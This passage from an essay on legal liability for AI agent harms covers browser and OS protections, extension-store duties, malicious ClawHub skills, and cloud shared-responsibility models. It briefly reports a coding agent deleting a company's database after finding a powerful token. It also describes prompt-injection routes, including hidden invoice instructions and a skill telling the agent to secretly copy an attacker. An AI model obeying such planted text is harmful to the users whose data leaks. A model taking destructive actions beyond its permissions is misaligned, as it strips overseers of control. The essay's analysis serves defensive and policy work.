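Google has built several protections into Chrome for its own agent, Gemini. Parker describes a check that limits the agent to sites relevant to its task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, though Google first released a simpler version that tracks only the second list. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an address can be used to leak private data. A second Gemini model, which isn't shown the web page, can block any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. The agent asks the user before it visits a banking or medical site or uses a saved password, and "will try to pause" before it sends a message or pays for something.

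Microsoft's Edge relies more on lists of sites. *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a preview in which the Copilot assistant could by default act only on sites from a curated list, unless the user approved another. In a stricter mode, the user had to approve each site. Edge also blocks known scam pages, and only a person can click past the block.

Windows can separate an agent from its user. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview that gives each agent its own account and a separate desktop. An administrator has to turn the feature on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer. In the first version, agents could access six common folders, including Documents and Downloads. Later versions ask the user first, but the choice covers all six folders, so a user can't share Downloads and keep Documents private.

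Microsoft has since added containers, which limit the files and network addresses a program can reach. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that they became generally available in October 2026. The developer or an administrator sets the limits, and Windows enforces them regardless of the model's output. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a Windows blog post from the same month, explains that an agent "cannot be its own security authority". A container might have saved PocketOS's database by keeping its coding agent away from the file that held the access token. It would do less for the invoice agent, which needs to reach Gmail. Once Windows allows that connection, a limit on network addresses can't let the agent read an invoice but stop it from forwarding the whole inbox.

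Android and Apple's operating systems kept programs apart long before agents existed. Android gives each app its own user ID and private storage, and an app needs the user's permission to operate other apps through the accessibility service. On a Mac, a program also needs permission to record the screen or control the computer. Apple confines iPhone apps more tightly, and they generally can't operate one another. These controls are good at limiting what an agent can reach, but once the user grants it access, they can't detect whose instructions it is following.

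The makers promise much less than these descriptions might suggest. Microsoft warns Windows users that hidden instructions could make an agent steal data or install malware. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* calls the browsing feature in Edge experimental and recommends watching it closely. Parker concedes that Chrome's scanner for prompt injection can't catch everything. Apple supplies macOS "as is" under its licence.

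A platform maker's protections don't automatically cover every agent. The ones Parker describes belong to Chrome's own agent, while Claude's extension brings its own model and checks. Google could fairly say that it can't supervise a rival's model. It could more easily apply its site restrictions to other companies' agents, because the browser can enforce them without knowing how the model works.

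### The defence of the sound component

A platform maker's best legal defence is that it supplied a sound, general-purpose product and somebody else built something unsafe on it. The American rule for component makers, set out in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, supports this defence. A component maker is liable if a defect in the component causes the harm. If the component is sound, its maker is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product's design, and that integration made the product defective.

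In the 1990s, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had sold Teflon to the company that made them. The courts largely sided with DuPont because Teflon was safe in many other uses and they did not expect a supplier of raw material to become an expert in jaw surgery. If suppliers were liable for everything their customers built, they would have to study every customer's design or stop selling to anyone whose product looked risky.

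This reasoning also applies well to Chrome, although Chrome isn't a component of Claude's extension in quite the same sense, since Anthropic didn't buy it and build it in. Google did not choose which messages Claude's extension would trust, and it can't study the design of every extension as closely as that extension's developer can. In Europe, Google could try the component maker's defence in the Product Liability Directive, as Arkose might, but it would more likely argue that Chrome was not defective.

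### Where the defence weakens

The rule protects a component's maker only if the component is sound. If a bug in Chrome let any website send messages that falsely appeared to come from claude.ai, Anthropic would have been entitled to rely on the address, and the fault would be Google's. A victim's case is stronger if the platform maker has said in advance which boundaries it guarantees. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft promises to defend the boundaries around an agent's workspace under its published criteria for security fixes. A victim could cite that promise as evidence that a hole in the workspace is a defect in Windows.

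Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. If an attacker exploits a bug that Google has already fixed, the company that shipped the old version is more reasonably held responsible than Google.

Platform makers could face many claims if they had to pay for every such bug. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) gives Microsoft's figures for its monthly security updates, which fixed fewer than 100 flaws in March 2026 and more than 1,000 in November. Most of those flaws will never cost anyone money, especially if users install the fixes quickly. Still, these numbers are one reason a platform maker would accept a duty to repair flaws more readily than strict liability.

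A platform maker also has a weaker defence if it chose to support agents. Nobody designed the web for agents, and a company whose browser merely happens to run one can plausibly claim to be a bystander. Microsoft, by contrast, gives agents their own accounts and encourages developers to rely on Windows to contain them. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) tells developers that they define the limits and Windows enforces them. If Windows then fails to enforce a limit that a developer set correctly, Microsoft can hardly blame the developer. Samsung may be in a similar position, since according to *Open Sesame!* it ships the Galaxy S26 phone with Perplexity's Comet browser installed and gives the browser operating-system-level access.

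A company that builds protections for agents may therefore take on more liability than one that builds none. Courts could reduce this disincentive by also treating a failure to build obvious protections as carelessness. A browser maker that knew about repeated attacks through its extension system would then gain little by doing nothing.

The defence is weakest when one company makes both the platform and the agent. Google makes Chrome and Gemini, Microsoft makes Windows, Edge and Copilot, and Perplexity makes Comet and its assistant. If Gemini leaks data from one site to another inside Chrome, Google can't argue that someone else built something unsafe on its browser. It wrote both parts, knew what each could do, and had publicly described the danger. The victim also doesn't have to find out whether the fault lay in the agent or the browser. The victim must still have suffered a loss that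 the law covers, and stolen money is as hard to recover from Google as from Anthropic.

### Would liability shut out rival agents?

If Google had to pay for harm done through Claude's extension, it could reduce the risk by banning the extension and offering users Gemini instead. Google could plausibly cite safety as its reason, and outsiders would find it hard to judge whether that was the real motive.

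*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses a similar conflict over who decides whether an agent may operate a user's online account. The paper is about services such as online shops, but browser makers have a similar power. It points out that the same technical restriction can both protect people and exclude competitors. In its economic model, a service that can block agents at will discourages investment in them, because it can wait until a developer has spent money adapting an agent to the service and then demand a share of the profit. If users instead have an unrestricted right to bring any agent, developers spend too little on safety because they don't bear all the harm their agents cause.

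One way to meet the objection is to make platform makers liable only for flaws in their own software. Google would then owe nothing for a mistake like Anthropic's in ClaudeBleed, and would have much less reason to ban Claude. It would still have some reason, because a bug in Chrome does more damage when a powerful agent runs in it, whoever made the agent.

Platform makers can also let their customers choose which agents to allow. ThreatRoundup describes new Windows controls that let a company's administrators find 60 kinds of agent on employees' computers and restrict any they haven't approved. The list includes Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot. This is less worrying than a ban by Microsoft itself, though Microsoft could still favour its own products through the default settings.

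Competition law limits how far makers can shut out rivals' agents, at least in Europe. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the makers of the largest operating systems to give rivals access to the same features that their own services use. The makers may restrict this access for security, but only in ways that are strictly necessary and proportionate. The duty covers operating systems and virtual assistants but not browsers, so it might not help an agent that Google kept out of Chrome.

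Zhang and Xu propose a certification system in which an agent that met a verifiable standard, for example by keeping records, collecting little data and letting users withdraw its authority, would have a protected right of access. The service could still refuse an agent that failed. Their simulations favour this arrangement over full control by either side, but the figures are illustrative and don't come from a real market. For browsers, certification would let Google exclude a dangerous extension without letting it exclude every competitor. An independent body would need to run the tests, since Google has an interest in failing Gemini's rivals.

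## The case for holding extension stores responsible

Google controls what extensions can do inside Chrome and, through the Chrome Web Store, which ones most people see. Forever Security's attack on five AI assistants needed a malicious extension, and people usually get extensions from a store. A victim could therefore try to hold the store responsible even if the browser worked as designed.

The store could have refused to list the extension. Many stores also gain from a large catalogue, through commissions, advertising or a product that more people want to use. When an extension turns out to be dangerous, a store can stop new downloads, and some can switch it off on every computer that has it.

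A victim can also find the store, while the publisher may be only a username, and a court judgment against such an account would be worth very little. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack on ClawHub, the marketplace for skills that extend the open-source agent OpenClaw. By 5 February 2026, security analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. Publishing a skill required only one file and an account more than a week old, and nothing distinguished the twelve accounts from those of honest newcomers.

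The argument from profit is weaker for ClawHub than for Apple, which takes a share of many App Store sales. OpenClaw doesn't support paid skills on ClawHub, so the store earns no commission, though free skills make the agent more attractive.

### Six duties and four questions

In *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, Bouzoukas (2026) imagines a finance team whose agent sorts invoice emails. Someone adds an extension advertised as able to reconcile the invoices, and a week later a supplier reports that a confidential attachment has gone to the wrong people. Nobody can tell which extension sent it, and the store can't confirm who published the extension or whether it changed after installation.

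Bouzoukas, a London technologist who works on platform governance, argues that a store should be able to answer four questions from its own records: what ran, what access it had at the time, what it changed, and when it stopped. To make that possible, a store would have six minimum duties:

1. Verify who published each extension and track its versions, so that a re-upload can't hide the source.
2. Disclose in plain language what the extension can access and do, and by default grant only the permissions it needs.
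3. Restrict risky actions by default, so that an extension can't make many harmful changes in quick succession.
4. Give users a readable history of what ran, what access it used and what it changed.
5. Keep a kill switch that actually stops the extension from running.
6. Remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify the affected users.

Stores would also publish the share of their extensions that have verified publishers and clear disclosures, and how long they typically take to disable and remove a bad extension. Independent reviewers could check these figures against the underlying logs.

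These duties concern prevention and evidence, and Bouzoukas does not propose that a store pay for every harmful extension. A court could still use these duties to judge whether a store was careless, much as the court in the stolen credit line case used guidance from bank regulators.

The hardest duty to meet is keeping the activity history, because a store has a record of which version it delivered but not of what that version did on someone's computer. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the store's installation tool may report an install if the user is logged in, but users can turn this reporting off, so ClawHub doesn't always have a record of who installed a skill. A store that recorded everything an extension did would also hold a detailed account of its users' work, which thieves would want. It would be safer for the agent to keep the history on the user's computer, and the user could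 then produce it in a dispute. OpenClaw could arrange this because it makes both the agent and the store. Google would need Anthropic's help to do it for Claude.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

Koi, the company that discovered ShadowPrompt, reports in *ClawHavoc* (2026) that it checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. They posed as useful tools such as YouTube summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers, and their instructions told the user to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which takes passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, it was a trojan that could record keystrokes.

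Of the other six, two offered a working search of a betting market but also gave the attacker control of the computer. Another, presented as a weather tool, sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills on a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700.

*From Automation to Infection*, published by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal on 2 February 2026, covers more than 3,016 skills. Hundreds had malicious characteristics, some because of deliberate attacks and others because of careless programming. One publisher, hightower6eu, was responsible for 314 skills, all malicious. VirusTotal examined one of these in detail and found that no antivirus engine flagged it, because the file contained almost no code, only instructions on where to download the malware.

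*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, by researchers working for the security company Snyk. They confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious, and at least eight of those were still available to install when the paper was published.

ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal scan every new skill. OpenClaw said it would block skills the scan found malicious, put a warning on suspicious ones and rescan the whole catalogue daily. It also cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in ordinary English has no virus signature. ClawHub has since become stricter. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Publishing* as of late November, a new release doesn't appear in search and can't be downloaded until it passes the automated checks.

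Later evidence suggests that removal worked, but slowly. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,157 ClawHub skills collected on 20 April and confirmed 627 as malicious. By 15 July only 23 of these were still identifiable in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious. But the April collection included 354 skills from hightower6eu, an account VirusTotal had publicly named eleven weeks earlier. ClawHub may already have blocked some of those downloads, so the collection doesn't prove that users could still install the skills. If they could, it would be the best evidence that the store was careless.

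### What the counts miss

Koi classed about 12% of skills as malicious in its first count, Snyk about 2%, and Zhao and colleagues just under 1%. These figures can't show how fast the problem shrank, because the researchers used different methods and the catalogue grew more than twentyfold between the first count and the last.

Koi's percentage is high partly because one campaign uploaded hundreds of near-identical skills. Snyk's is low partly because its researchers didn't have time to review every skill their scanner flagged, according to its technical report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). Zhao and colleagues reviewed all 2,473 skills that their scanner flagged, but their count excludes anything it missed. The scanner reads a skill without running it, so it can miss behaviour that depends on something the skill fetches later.

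Running a skill to test it can also miss harmful behavior. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills from two other directories and ran the suspicious ones in isolation for up to 60 seconds each. The researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, including an email skill with instructions to copy an attacker on messages to several recipients and not to mention it. A skill that waited two minutes before doing harm could have passed, and the researchers regard their total as a lower bound. The directories removed all 157 after receiving the report, but by then malicious skills had gone undetected for three months.

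Automated scanners also disagree with each other. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenClaw and the chip company NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. Of the skills flagged by any scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. ClawHub's automated review, which combines the three, labelled 206 skills malicious, but no person had checked those labels for the published data. A store that relies on one scanner will therefore miss much of what another would flag, but it will remove many harmless skills if it blocks everything that any scanner flags.

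None of these studies measures how many people lost anything. Download counts are a poor substitute, because the ClawHub attackers inflated them to make their extensions look popular.

### What happened in browser stores

Browser extension stores have a longer record. In 2015, Jagpal and colleagues at Google reported that three years of screening in the Chrome Web Store had detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly a tenth of everything submitted. They removed half of these within 25 minutes of creation. Fewer than 100 escaped immediate detection, but those reached more than 50 million users, so a store with a high detection rate can still expose many people.

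Hsu, Tran and Fass found much longer delays in a 2024 study of extensions listed between July 2020 and February 2023. Those that Google eventually removed as malware had been available for 380 days on average and had about 280 million users in total. The 25 minutes in Google's study is a median. A few extensions that survive for years can greatly raise an average but barely affect a median.

The later study relies on Google's removals, so it leaves out malware that Google never found. The 380 days may include months when an extension was still harmless, and the study counts a person with two bad extensions twice. Google said in 2024 that less than 1% of installs from its store included malware. That is compatible with the study, since a small share of a huge number of installs can still affect millions of people.

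### Three stores' rules

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs an extension store with rules similar to Google's. ClawHub's rules differ from theirs most for skills already on a user's computer.

| | Chrome Web Store | Firefox Add-ons | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Registration fee and two-step login; businesses must give contact details for EU users | Mozilla account with two-step login; no general identity check | GitHub account above a minimum age |
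| Review | Automated checks, plus human review of some extensions | Automated checks; human review may come after listing, but comes first for "Recommended" extensions | Automated checks before release |
| Updates after approval | Store reviews them; Chrome installs them automatically and asks the user if they need significant new permissions | Store checks them; Firefox installs them automatically and asks about significant new permissions | Store checks each version; users can run an update command |
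| Remote disabling | Yes, for malware | Yes, through a blocklist | Store can block new downloads; no stated power over installed copies |
| Notice to users | Chrome warns about installed extensions removed as malware or for breaking the rules | Firefox tells users about blocked extensions | Scan results on the store page; no stated notice to people who installed the skill |

None of the three generally checks identity documents. OpenClaw forbids publishers from switching accounts to evade a ban, but the rule is hard to enforce because anyone can open another account and wait. Anthropic is stricter with developers who submit software for Claude, requiring them to provide verified contact details. It also bans hidden instructions and skills that make Claude fetch new instructions from elsewhere.

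Google and Mozilla can disable an extension remotely because each makes both the browser and the store. A ClawHub skill is a folder on the user's computer. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains how staff hide listings and ban publishers, but it includes no measures to protect people who already have the skill. ClawHub's *Security* promises public disclosure if a failure of the service lets malicious content reach users. But a public announcement helps only those who see it, and a skill that got past the scanner might not count as a failure of the service. Since OpenClaw also makes the agent, it could have the agent check a list of banned skills before running a skill.

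### American immunity and the Amazon cases

In the United States, a store's main protection is Section 230, a 1996 law under which an online service can't be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. Congress wrote it with message boards in mind, but courts have applied it to apps. In *Diep v. Apple*, users downloaded a fake cryptocurrency wallet from the App Store, and it stole their money. The Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that Section 230 barred claims that Apple should have kept the app out.

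The court did not, however, apply Section 230 to claims that Apple itself had misled customers about the App Store's safety, although these failed because the complaint lacked detail. A store that advertises its extensions as safe therefore takes a legal risk that ClawHub mostly avoids by telling users that a clean scan doesn't make a skill safe. Payments may also fall outside the immunity. In a 2022 case about gambling apps, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 protected app stores for hosting the apps but not for processing payments.

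A victim could argue that a program that runs on someone's computer is more than information. That argument is weakest for a skill that consists only of written instructions. Such a skill may also fall outside the EU's Product Liability Directive, so its victims could have difficulty with their claims in both the United States and the EU.

Lawsuits over goods sold on Amazon show another way to hold a marketplace liable. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a replacement laptop battery from an outside seller exploded and burned the buyer. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the package. Section 230 did not apply because the claim concerned Amazon's part in the sale, not the words on the product page. In 2021, the Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a case about a toddler who swallowed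 a battery from a remote control. It held that Amazon was not the seller under Texas law because it had never owned the product.

An extension store delivers the product from its own servers, which makes it somewhat like Amazon in the California case. But no court has firmly extended that reasoning to free software. Even if one did, strict liability would rarely cover stolen money.

### European rules for platforms

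Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a store that hosts other people's extensions is not liable for illegal ones unless it knows about them and fails to act quickly. For damages claims, a store counts as knowing if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Governments can't require it to monitor everything it hosts. After Koi gave ClawHub a list of 341 malicious skills, ClawHub could hardly have claimed not to know about them.

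The Act also contains versions of two of Bouzoukas's duties. A platform where consumers make contracts with businesses must collect those businesses' names and contact details. If the platform learns that one of them sold an illegal product, it must tell the consumers who bought it in the previous six months, or publish a notice if it can't contact them all. Platforms run by small companies are generally exempt, and the duties probably don't cover hobbyists who give away skills, because they probably aren't businesses.

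The Product Liability Directive adds a narrow form of strict liability. Under Article 8(4), a platform can be liable in the same way as a distributor if it presents a product in a way that would make an average consumer think the platform, or a trader under its control, was supplying it. Even then, the platform is liable only if the victim asks it to identify a responsible company in the EU, such as the maker or importer, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month.

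Most stores avoid this liability by displaying the publisher's name. A "featured" badge probably wouldn't change that, though a store that put its own brand on other people's skills might be liable. Where the rule applies, it gives the store a good reason to find out who its publishers are, because it can't name a company it never identified.

### Two ways an extension goes bad

Suppose the small business owner from the earlier example installs an invoice skill that was malicious from its first day on ClawHub. The publisher is guilty but untraceable. In an American court, Section 230 would probably defeat a claim that the store should have screened the skill better. In Europe, the store would probably owe nothing if the owner installed the skill before anyone reported it. But if the store had received a credible report weeks earlier and left the skill up, the owner would have a serious argument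 for holding it liable, though stolen money is usually hard to recover.

An extension that is safe when listed can also become malicious later, and a review at the time of listing can't detect that. In 2020 the developer of The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users, sold it to an unknown buyer. Google removed it as malware in February 2021 and disabled users' copies. In December 2024, attackers tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into giving them access to its Chrome extension. The store approved their malicious update, which stayed available for about a day.

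Victims could identify and sue Cyberhaven, which removed the malicious update soon after discovering it. The store bore less responsibility unless the malicious code was easy to spot. Victims are worse off when an extension is sold, because the new owner may be anonymous while the extension keeps the reputation its former owner earned. On ClawHub, for example, a transferred package keeps its statistics and release history, according to Tessl's *clawhub moderation*, a copy of instructions for ClawHub staff.

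A store that processes an extension's transfer to a new owner is one of the few parties that know about it. The store could tell users and have a person review the next update, which would take far less work than reviewing every update this carefully. Victims could also argue that the transfer system is the store's own conduct and so falls outside Section 230, though this argument is largely untested. The store would still miss some sales, since a developer can hand over a password or sell the whole company.

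### What stores would say in reply

Stores can fairly object that no review catches everything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that downloads its own instructions every time it runs, so its operator can change what the agent does without submitting anything to the store. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that skills can still cause harm in combination even if each one passes a safety review. No store or developer has much reason to pay for testing combinations when everyone else would share the benefit.

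This is a good objection to making stores pay for every bad extension, but it doesn't excuse a slow response. Bouzoukas accepts that incidents will happen and asks for rapid containment and clear evidence. A store that can't predict an attack can still disable the extension and warn its users. Some screening also takes little effort. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend holding back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it, and 13.4% of the skills they scanned had one.

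The objection that small and open stores would close is more serious. The MCP Registry, a community-run list of connectors between agents and outside services, tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". A single lawsuit could shut down a project like that. Developers could still share their connectors on code-hosting sites or by direct link, where users might get no warnings at all. A law could require volunteer stores to act on reports but exempt them from damages for attacks nobody had reported. The exemption should not depend on staff numbers alone, since a tiny team can run a store that reaches millions of agents.

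Large companies could also benefit from strict rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Bouzoukas acknowledges that minimum standards can become a "moat" if they turn into a proprietary certification badge, but argues that small stores can implement the basic duties and that outsiders can check them. This argument is convincing for publisher records and a list of banned extensions, but less so for damages, because Google can absorb a large judgment and a new store may be unable to buy insurance against one. Limiting liability to a store's own failures, such as ignoring a credible report or not disabling a known malicious extension when it could, would reduce the large companies' advantage, because even a small store can read its reports and act on them.

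## The case for dividing duties by layer, as in cloud computing

Making each company liable only for its own failures works best if everyone knows in advance which failures those are. Cloud computing companies, which rent out computers and software over the internet, have tried to settle this with a shared responsibility model, a published table of which security tasks are the provider's and which are the customer's. In 2026 two industry bodies adapted this model to AI agents. If their version works, an investigator could look up who should have prevented each part of a hijack.

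### How the line moves

In the cloud, the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it puts there. The exact line depends on what the customer rents. A company that rents a bare machine has to install and update the operating system itself. On a managed platform the provider does that, and the customer brings an application and its data. With finished software, such as web email, the provider runs the application too. In simplified form, Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* divides the work like this:

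| | Bare machines | Managed platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, devices and accounts | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Application | Customer | Shared | Microsoft |
| Operating system | Customer | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Buildings and physical machines | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

The customer always keeps the duties in the top row, since only the customer knows which employees should see which files. But the provider designs the login page and decides what a stolen password or key can do, so a breach through a customer's account can still result largely from the provider's choices. This was the central issue in two large breaches.

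### Capital One, 2019

In 2019 a hacker stole data on about 98 million Americans who had applied for Capital One credit cards. The bank kept the data on machines and storage rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It had misconfigured a firewall, which let an outsider send requests through it. Programs on an AWS machine can get temporary credentials from a "metadata service" at an address that only that machine can reach. The hacker requested credentials through the firewall and used them to copy the bank's files. The firewall was much like a hijacked agent, because it had real powers and no way of detecting that the requests came from an outsider.

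Under the shared responsibility model, this was Capital One's mistake, because the bank had configured the firewall and decided what its credentials could access. AWS took that view, saying its service had "functioned as designed" (Ramel, 2019). Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren disagreed. In a letter quoted in *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office, they argued that Amazon knew, or should have known, about this kind of attack, that its competitors had dealt with it years earlier, and that Amazon therefore "shares some responsibility". AWS's security chief had already told Wyden that the technique "was not the primary factor", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*.

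In line with the table, the OCC (2020), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, held Capital One responsible. It fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud and for correcting the problems too slowly.

The courts were less willing to excuse the cloud provider. Card applicants sued both Capital One and Amazon, and in September 2020 a federal judge in Virginia refused to dismiss most of the claims. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) notes that Amazon stayed in the case despite having only an indirect relationship with the applicants. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court’s Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020), both companies then argued that Virginia's negligence law had so far covered only physical injury. The judge asked the state's supreme court about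 the duty of care, but that court declined to answer.

The parties settled while Amazon's request for judgment was still pending, so the court never decided whether Amazon owed the applicants anything. Capital One paid the $190 million and the settlement released both companies, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. The dispute took a lot of work even though the division of duties had been published. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022), the applicants' lawyers had by then gone through nearly three million pages of the companies' documents and taken 48 depositions.

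AWS released a safer metadata service in November 2019, four months after the bank announced the breach. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that a program must first get a secret token through an unusual type of request, which badly configured firewalls rarely pass on. By default, the reply carrying the token can't leave the machine. AWS still described the old version as "fully secure" and left it switched on. AWS did not announce until 2023 that new types of machine would use the safer version unless the customer chose otherwise (InfoQ, 2023). AWS guidance warns that machines from before mid-2024 may still run the old one.

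The customer made the mistake, but AWS, as the provider, could greatly reduce the danger of that mistake for everyone. The table gave AWS little reason to hurry, because AWS had already met the duties it assigned to the provider.

### Snowflake, 2024

In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to log in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data. The security company Mandiant investigated and found that the affected accounts did not require a second login step, such as a code from a phone. It found no sign of a break-in to Snowflake's own systems. Accounts and access are the customer's job in every column of the table, so this seems an even easier case for blaming customers.

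But until July 2024, Snowflake gave its customers' administrators no way to require the second step for all their users. That October, it made the step the default for users of newly created accounts. Here too, the provider could have closed a gap that the table lists as the customers' responsibility.

At least 165 organisations lost data in the Snowflake extortion campaign. The plaintiffs say more than 500 million people were affected, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Regarding Initial Case Management Conference* (2024). A Canadian hacker admitted involvement in August 2026 (Coker, 2026, *Canadian Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Snowflake Extortion Campaign*), but a hacker is unlikely to have the money to compensate that many people.

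The victims therefore sued the companies, and the judge has let them pursue provider and customers together. In October 2025 Snowflake failed to get negligence and consumer protection claims dismissed in a case brought by parents and students from Los Angeles, whose school district was a Snowflake customer (Bloomberg Law, *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs*, 2025). Two other customers, Ticketmaster and LendingTree, also remain in the litigation. The judge rejected attempts to force claims into arbitration (Grande, *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*, 2025). These rulings mean only that the claims are plausible enough to continue. Some claims have since ended without any finding of fault. One group permanently dropped its claims against Snowflake, and the dismissal order's reference to "releasing parties" suggests a settlement (U.S. District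 Court for the District of Montana, *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs*, 2025).

A California court reached a similar conclusion about Accellion, which sold companies a file-transfer tool. Inside Class Actions (2024) reports that the court found Accellion plausibly owed a duty of care to consumers whose data was exposed, even though they were customers of the companies that bought the tool. An AI vendor should therefore not expect a responsibility table to defeat an outsider's claim at an early stage. How much the table would count at trial is unknown, because these cases keep settling.

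### CoSAI's five layers

A cloud table has two parties, too few for an agent whose model, program and hosting may come from three different companies. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved on 26 May, has five layers:

- business and usage, which covers the deployer's policies, staff training and legal compliance;
- information, meaning the data and the rules on who may use it;
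- application, the program that connects the model to users and tools, including agents;
- platform, the services that run the model;
- model, including its training, testing and documentation.

Each layer contains several components, and each should have exactly one accountable party. The "accountable" party answers for a task, even if someone else, the "responsible" party, does it.

CoSAI illustrates the idea with a prompt injection that makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for the isolation between customers' systems, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer is accountable for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot from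 reaching the data. The deployer must classify the data properly, decide what the chatbot can access, and prepare for incidents.

An engineer could use this to organise a repair, but the example assigns each party tasks but no share of the loss. If all four failed and the leak cost someone $8,000, the framework would not indicate whether they should split the loss equally or the developer should pay most of it.

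CoSAI also names who answers for the condition of each kind of text a model receives:

| Text the model receives | Bare machines | Managed platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Standing instructions | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Prompts for planning, using tools and working in steps | Customer | Agent platform provider | Application developer |
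| Built-in safety instructions | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

CoSAI counts Anthropic's Claude as finished software. If Claude reads an invoice in a user's inbox that has instructions hidden in white text, the invoice most naturally counts as a retrieved document, so Anthropic would be responsible for it as the application developer. Yet Microsoft makes customers of its AI services accountable for "mitigating prompt injection risks". The difference is partly that many of those customers build their own applications, but a business that consulted both documents about the same email could still get opposite answers about who is responsible.

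Accountability also shifts as the agent becomes more independent. When a person starts every action, the user or the deployer holds most of it. When the agent carries out approved plans or works within guardrails, accountability passes to the application developer, and at the most independent levels the provider of the agent platform shares it. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, by contrast, users remain responsible for what their agents do on their behalf. CoSAI's approach is fairer to users who can't step in because they aren't watching, but it is less convincing when they chose not to watch. In the July version of ClaudeBleed, for example, the attack ran silently only for people who had turned approvals off. The framework partly allows for this by keeping organisations accountable for the limits they set.

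CoSAI sometimes breaks its own rule of one accountable party. It marks responsibility for retrieved documents on a managed platform as shared, and it has two companies share accountability for the most independent agents. Its summary table labels every layer on bare machines both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", although its definitions of those labels contradict each other. A company could exploit any of these inconsistencies in a dispute.

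### The Cloud Security Alliance's ten layers

The agent model that the Cloud Security Alliance released four weeks later starts with five roles in the supply chain: the cloud provider, the model provider, the provider of "orchestrated" services that coordinate AI components, the application provider and the AI customer. The Alliance had already divided controls among these roles. In the new model, it maps that division onto ten layers of an agent's architecture to find duties that the older scheme missed, such as those that arise when one agent hands part of its work to another.

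The two bodies differ most over who is accountable for the agent as a whole. CoSAI divides the system into components and gives each its own accountable party, so a deployer can attribute the harm to the layer that failed. The Alliance also divides up the controls, but holds the agent's owner accountable for every action, regardless of which supplier failed. The Alliance's approach is easier for the customer who paid a forged invoice to use because it identifies one accountable party, while CoSAI's is more useful to the owner, who wants to know which supplier to pursue afterwards.

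CoSAI's scheme makes a deployer less accountable as the agent gains independence, whereas the Alliance's keeps the owner fully accountable. The Alliance's approach can leave a small business responsible for a long chain of agents it cannot inspect.

### PocketOS: four companies and no attacker

The deletion of PocketOS's database is a useful test because no criminal was involved. A Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted it after finding a powerful access token. PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, have both published accounts of the incident.

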